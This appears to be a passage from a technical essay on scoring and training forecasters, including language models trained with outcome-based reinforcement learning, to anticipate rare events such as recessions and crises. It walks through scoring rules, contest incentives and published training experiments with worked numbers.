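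If a system extremizes forecasts away from 50% and then applies a 2% minimum, an 80% forecast still becomes 92%, but a 5% warning falls to 0.6% and is then raised only to 2%. The minimum limits the loss from a miss but doesn't restore the warning. If the base rate is 1%, extremizing away from the base rate instead would raise the warning to 15%, and the minimum would not affect it.

Caps also work badly when a question has many possible outcomes. If 50 teams could win a championship and each gets at least 2%, the minimums add up to 100%, so no team can be the favorite. The same minimum would overstate the chance of a disaster that happens once in a thousand years, so a cap should depend on how often the system makes mistakes and on how rare the event is.

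## Scoring and training that reward being right early

A forecaster who correctly gives a crisis a 10% chance when the consensus is 2% will still look wrong nine times out of ten. Proper scoring rules already give this forecaster a better score on average, so there is no need to add a bonus for dissent. But the advantage is small and slow to appear, and some common ways of judging forecasters remove it.

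### How long a correct dissent takes to show

If the crisis happens, the dissenter's Brier score is 0.81 and the consensus's is 0.9604, a gain of 0.1504. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, a loss of 0.0096. With a true chance of 10%, the average gain is

0.1 × 0.1504 − 0.9 × 0.0096 = 0.0064

which is also the square of the eight-point gap. On any single question the gain has a standard deviation of 0.048, more than seven times its average. The expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors only after (2 × 0.048/0.0064)², or 225, independent questions. On the log score the dissenter gains 1.61 when the crisis happens and loses 0.085 when it doesn't, and about 145 questions are enough.

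| Consensus | Correct forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,536 | 1,244 |
| 2% | 10% | 225 | 145 |
| 12% | 30% | 104 | 84 |

Even with this many questions, the dissenter has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions.

The dissenter gets the better Brier score only if more than 6% of the events happen, the midpoint between the two forecasts. In a contest of 20 questions, at least two events would have to happen, and there is a 39% chance that fewer will. With one recession question a year in one country, it would take about a century to tell which forecaster is better, even in the easiest row of the table. Pooling countries helps less than it seems to, because a single crisis can cause recessions in dozens of countries at once.

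The log score needs fewer questions because the dissenter's total lead on it is the logarithm of how many times more probable the dissenter's forecasts made the actual outcomes than the consensus forecasts did. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cite a theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which implies that when one of two candidate forecasts is exactly right, no test separates them more reliably than one based on this lead.

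### Scores measured against the consensus

A contest can subtract the consensus's score from each forecaster's own. If q is what the forecaster believes, p what they report and c the consensus, the expected lead on the Brier score is

(q − c)² − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the reported forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q, so subtracting the consensus score doesn't change which forecast is best. Someone who believes the probability is 2% expects to lose 0.0064 by reporting 10%, and someone who copies the consensus scores exactly zero. The relative score measures useful dissent but doesn't encourage more of it.

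Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed a similar rule in 2004, which gives each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Metaculus' Peer score also compares each prediction with all the others on the same question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Subtracting the average score of the others differs slightly from subtracting the score of their average forecast. If two people say 2% and 10%, someone who copies their average of 6% beats their average Brier score by 0.0016 whatever happens. A copier can therefore still earn a positive score under such a rule.

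The argument also assumes that the consensus doesn't react to the forecaster. A person who publishes a convincing warning may persuade everyone else to adopt it and so lose their advantage over the consensus. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) criticizes Metaculus tournaments for discouraging people from sharing information, which is a serious drawback if the contest is meant to provide early warning.

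An organizer who cares most about surprises can give extra weight to questions where the consensus is below 5%. This is safe because everyone knows the weight before the outcome. A weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast. If a crisis counts k times as much as a quiet year, a forecaster who believes p should report

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k at 10, a forecaster who believes 2% should say 17%.

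Prediction markets reward the same advantage with money. A hundred contracts bought at 2 cents each cost $2 and pay $10 on average if the true chance is 10%. Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a better expected score than the price can always make an expected profit, if the market is liquid enough and the bets match the scoring rule. A forecaster with a worse expected score than the price can sometimes profit too. In one of their examples, the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 90%, so the forecast is less accurate than the price but buying still makes money on average.

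### Credit for being early

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question to reward updating. Suppose a forecaster and the consensus both start at 5% and end at 40% on a question open for 100 days, but the forecaster moves on day 20 and the consensus on day 80. If the event happens on the last day, the Brier score for the final forecast is 0.36 for both. The time-averaged Brier scores are 0.47 for the forecaster and 0.79 for the consensus.

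If the event doesn't happen, the early mover scores worse, averaging 0.13 against 0.03 with the same forecasts. Moving early improves the expected score only if the chance of the event was above 22.5% during those 60 days, so a time-averaged score doesn't reward a forecaster simply for raising the alarm first.

Questions that close as soon as the event happens need more care, because averaging the score over the days the question was open can reward forecasts that are too high. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of occurring within 100 days, and would come on day 25 if it came at all. The first day's forecast then counts for 1/25 of the score if the crisis happens and 1/100 if it doesn't. This gives the forecast four times as much weight when the crisis happens, so by the formula above the best first-day forecast is 31% instead of 10%. Dividing the sum of the daily scores by the scheduled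 100 days in both cases removes the distortion.

### Putting weight on the tails

For numerical forecasts, an evaluator can give more weight to some thresholds in the CRPS than to others:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who cares only about contractions could set w to 1 below zero growth and 0 above it. Suppose an economy will either shrink 2% or grow 3%. A forecaster who gives the contraction a 30% chance scores 0.98 if it happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, where lower is better. One who gives it a 10% chance scores 1.62 if it happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.42 and the second's is 0.50. These scores would be the same if either forecaster expected 5% growth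 in a good year instead of 3%.

The choice of which tail to weight matters when scoring language models. On fast-growing series, more capable models put the top of their range too high, so weighting high thresholds would emphasize the overshoot, while weighting low thresholds would test whether the models had allowed for a collapse.

A tail-weighted score measures something more relevant, but it doesn't necessarily need less data. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary log score often distinguished a correct forecast from a wrong one better than scores focused on the far tail did, because it also used the evidence from ordinary cases. An evaluator with little data might report both scores.

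### Contests with one prize

When only the top scorer wins, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that forecasters do best by reporting honestly. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows more generally that people who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward zero or one.

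With many contestants, the incentive can lead some to understate a risk and others to exaggerate it. Suppose 100 people all believe that a crisis has a 2% chance, and the best score on that one question wins, with ties broken by lot. If all 100 report 0%, each has a 1% chance of the prize. Anyone who reports a higher number instead wins alone if the crisis comes, which doubles their chance. The incentives balance when 98 people report 0% and two report 100%, and one of those two wins if the crisis comes. Nobody reports the 2% they all believe, although the average forecast is still 2%.

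Some real contestants choose their forecasts to beat the other entrants. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modeled the other entries as well as the games and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues describe the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who preferred predictions that few competitors shared. They also explain how a contestant can bet on one hidden cause behind many questions. For example, someone who assumes a recession throughout will get dozens of answers about jobs, prices and elections right or wrong together. This improves the chance of winning but makes the forecasts less accurate on average.

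Choosing the winner by highest total score is the most popular method, according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024). Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without some randomness can always give a strict incentive for honesty. Their alternative is a lottery among n forecasters, in which each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

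where the score is 1 − (p − y)². In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 95%. Honesty pays, but luck decides almost everything. A version with a separate lottery for each event picks the best forecaster nearly every time once there are enough events. It keeps its guarantee of honesty only if forecasters treat the events as independent, and a financial crisis would violate that assumption.

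Prizes can influence a language model's forecasts because its developers choose which version to enter, publish or keep training. If a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one at the top of a leaderboard, a version that made one bold forecast and happened to be right has an advantage over a well-calibrated one.

### Grading only the events that happened

Looking back after a crisis for those who predicted it is a poor way to test forecasters, as Lerch and colleagues show with a simulation. Each outcome is a signal plus noise, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster sees the signal and gives the correct distribution. Another knows only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

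| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows only the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Sees the signal, adds 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

*Lower is better.*

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster but looks like the best when only extreme outcomes count. The extremist ranks last again under the tail-weighted score, which also counts false alarms. When the signal is strong enough, the correct forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as recessions.

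The economists' record shows how much this matters. Someone who predicted a recession every year in each of the 63 countries An and colleagues studied would have caught all 153 recessions and raised 1,153 false alarms. If every forecast were 100%, the Brier score over all the years would be 0.88. Always forecasting 0% would score 0.12, and always forecasting the 12% base rate would score 0.10.

The same error hurts honest forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even a calibrated forecaster's predictions before extreme events look too mild when the record is sorted by outcome. Forecasters can also face prosecution. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

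The same weakness affects FutureSearch's failed forecasts and the series that Merrill and colleagues chose because the trends broke. A test could avoid it by including every series that had tripled in a year, whatever happened next.

### How models learn from outcomes

Preference feedback rewards answers that sound right. Developers can instead reward forecasts that prove accurate. They can do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

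A typical system takes a question that resolved after the model's training data ended and shows the model news from before a chosen date. The model writes several answers, each with its reasoning and a probability. A program scores each probability p against the outcome y, often as 1 − (p − y)², and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the above-average answers and less likely to write the others. The most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

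That last division can train the model to misjudge rare events. Suppose a crisis has a true chance of 10%, and a model gives four answers to a question about whether it will happen. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model toward (+) or away from (−) each answer.

| Answer | If no crisis | If crisis | Average push | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.043 | −0.202 | +0.018 | +0.485 |
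| 5% | +0.041 | −0.144 | +0.022 | +0.482 |
| 10% | +0.033 | −0.052 | +0.025 | +0.421 |
| 40% | −0.117 | +0.398 | −0.065 | −1.388 |

Dividing differences in score by the standard deviation makes training favor an answer of 2% instead of the correct one. A crisis produces large differences, and the division shrinks them until one crisis affects training no more than one quiet year does.

Rewarding a model for beating the consensus would change nothing here, because the consensus's score is the same for every answer in the group and disappears when the program subtracts the average. Giving more weight to questions with a confident consensus would have an effect, and it would still reward honest probabilities.

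Training can only reinforce answers the model gives. If the model gives a crisis a 2% chance in all eight of its attempts, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing, even if the crisis happens. If earlier training has made unusual forecasts rare, later training therefore has fewer chances to reinforce one that was right.

### What the training experiments found

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of that division in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with a Brier reward and one pass in chronological order. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large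 Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early.

Their best system added about 100,000 synthetic questions, used a different algorithm that omits the division, and combined seven forecasts. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

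In simulated bets against the market, the model made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. The model's bets did no better than chance when the market was highly confident. This last result is the most relevant to turning points and is discouraging, although the test may have included too few surprises to detect a small edge.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to name an outcome and give their confidence q that it was right. The researchers generated about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, from news articles. A model earned 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer was right and −q² if it was wrong.

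With that reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, even with the best possible stated confidence q, while "Unknown" earns zero without risk. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Because the extra point doesn't depend on q, misstating confidence still doesn't increase the expected reward.

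Their 8-billion-parameter model then had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions. Calibration also improved on general knowledge and science tests. But the extra point still favors the single most likely answer, which is often the conventional one. The team also kept the plain Brier reward for yes-or-no questions, so a model asked whether a recession is coming would get no extra incentive to consider one.

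More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before cleaning. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training on the uncurated questions made models worse.

Mantic fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", and the resulting model was part of the best team in Aitchison and colleagues' study. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 50% would score 0. Mantic's system includes a tool that has the model describe and weight several scenarios for when the event might occur, which at least forces it to consider a break from the trend. Without that tool and the company's research notes, training added only three points.

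The training questions ran to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so Mantic's model could have learned something about the test period from later questions. But its forecasts became less like those of other leading models, so training on outcomes doesn't seem to push models toward a shared opinion, at least in this case.

In the experiments by Turtel and Mantic, the model read material that someone else had gathered. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for itself while training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, it scored 0.254 (lower is better) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a gap too small to be meaningful on so few questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. When the models could see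 the market price, their scores improved to between 0.186 and 0.215, but none reliably beat the market. The team had removed every question priced below 10% or above 90%, so the experiment can't show whether training helps with outcomes the market considers very unlikely.

One of their published examples shows that a forecast can score well despite bad reasoning. The question, as of June 11, 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model relied on events from 2018 and considered what Trump might do "if elected 2024". It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, and the reward for such a forecast is 0.96. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead a model to rationalize outcomes in this way.

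Other results suggest that models get the easy gains quickly. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe, trains on 1,024 questions and gets most of its improvement in the first pass through them. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions for eight days and found that accuracy and Brier scores generally improved. A model can't learn much about financial crises from so few questions, so it is probably learning valuable general habits, such as how confident to be. Lightning Rod Labs (2026), where several of Turtel's team work, reports that its small Foresight-v3 model ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July, though entrants see crowd prices on half of the questions.

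### Why rare events teach so little

If 500 of 10,000 training questions are about events with a 2% chance, about ten of those events will happen. Several may come from the same war or market crash, and a model could memorize that episode. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model can also learn from each training question about the period that later questions cover. Sorting the questions by date prevents the model from learning the future, but then the model only practices forecasting a short way ahead.

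The Brier reward makes the problem worse because training has far more to gain from improving forecasts of uncertain elections than of unlikely crises. Correcting a forecast from 2% to the true probability of 10% gains 0.0064 on average, while correcting one from 50% to a true 70% gains 0.04, about six times as much. Under the log score, the two corrections gain almost the same amount, 0.084 and 0.082.

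Under the log score, a model that forecasts 0.1% loses 6.9 points when the event happens, so a few surprises or wrongly settled questions can dominate training. Mantic found the Brier reward more stable, possibly for this reason. Limiting the loss improves stability but removes any incentive to distinguish between the smallest probabilities. With a limit of 5 points, a model that forecasts 0.1% loses no more than one that forecasts 0.67% if the event happens.

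### What training toward the market price would teach

An outcome is only yes or no, whereas a market price is a probability. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the randomness of outcomes matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the true answer. In another, it depended on a random draw that turned an answer of 30, for example, into 100 with 30% probability and into 0 otherwise, like the outcome of an event with a 30% chance of happening.

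After 512 examples, models trained on the true answers were right about 75% of the time, and models trained on the random draws about 65%. Models rewarded only for the correct format scored about 67.5%, so the models had learned nothing useful from the random draws. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up answering 50% every time.

Outcome training can work, since other teams succeeded with far more questions. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says this weakens the outcome-based results. The general point about noise still holds.

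Levy then rewarded small models for matching the price on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and they came closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Since the test also measured closeness to that price, it couldn't show whether the models had become better forecasters than the crowd.

A model trained on market prices learns the average price that traders would set given the same news. That could correct a stale price or an odd one in a thin market. But if traders consistently price turning points such as crises at 2% when the true chance is 10%, the model will learn to forecast 2% too. It will learn this quickly, because every such question trains it toward the same error, without the noise of actual outcomes.

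A compromise would be to reward the model for predicting the price a month later. If a crisis is building and the price goes from 2% to 9%, a model that had forecast 10% would get credit before anyone knows the outcome. This would teach the model to move earlier than the crowd, but also to anticipate mistaken panics, such as the one after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The reward would therefore still have to depend partly on the final outcome.

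### Simulated breaks

Simulated worlds could supply as many breaks as a developer wants. The developer can also run the same situation many times, which solves the problem of noisy outcomes. If a civilization's treasury collapses in 300 of 1,000 runs started from the same turn of a game, the model's target can be 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. For an event that happens in 2% of runs, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Levy's mathematics test suggests that models would learn much faster from such targets than from a single run of history.

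A game's designers decide how often crises occur in it, so a model trained on the game can learn the wrong rate. Most treasuries in the Freeciv games collapsed, and a model trained on those games might learn to predict that almost every boom ends in collapse. Training sets that deliberately include extra crises have the same problem. If crises are ten times as common in training as in reality, a model should learn to forecast a 17% chance when the true chance is 2%. A developer who knows the factor can correct the forecast by dividing its odds by ten, but nobody knows the right factor for a new kind of crisis.

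It is also unclear whether the skill would carry over to real data. Chandak and colleagues saw calibration improve on unrelated tests, which is encouraging, but the models in *WhatIf-Bench* did much worse on events unlike any in the history they had seen. A good experiment would train one copy of a model on simulated series with breaks and another on simulated series without them, then compare the two on real records such as the measles data, including the outbreaks that kept growing.
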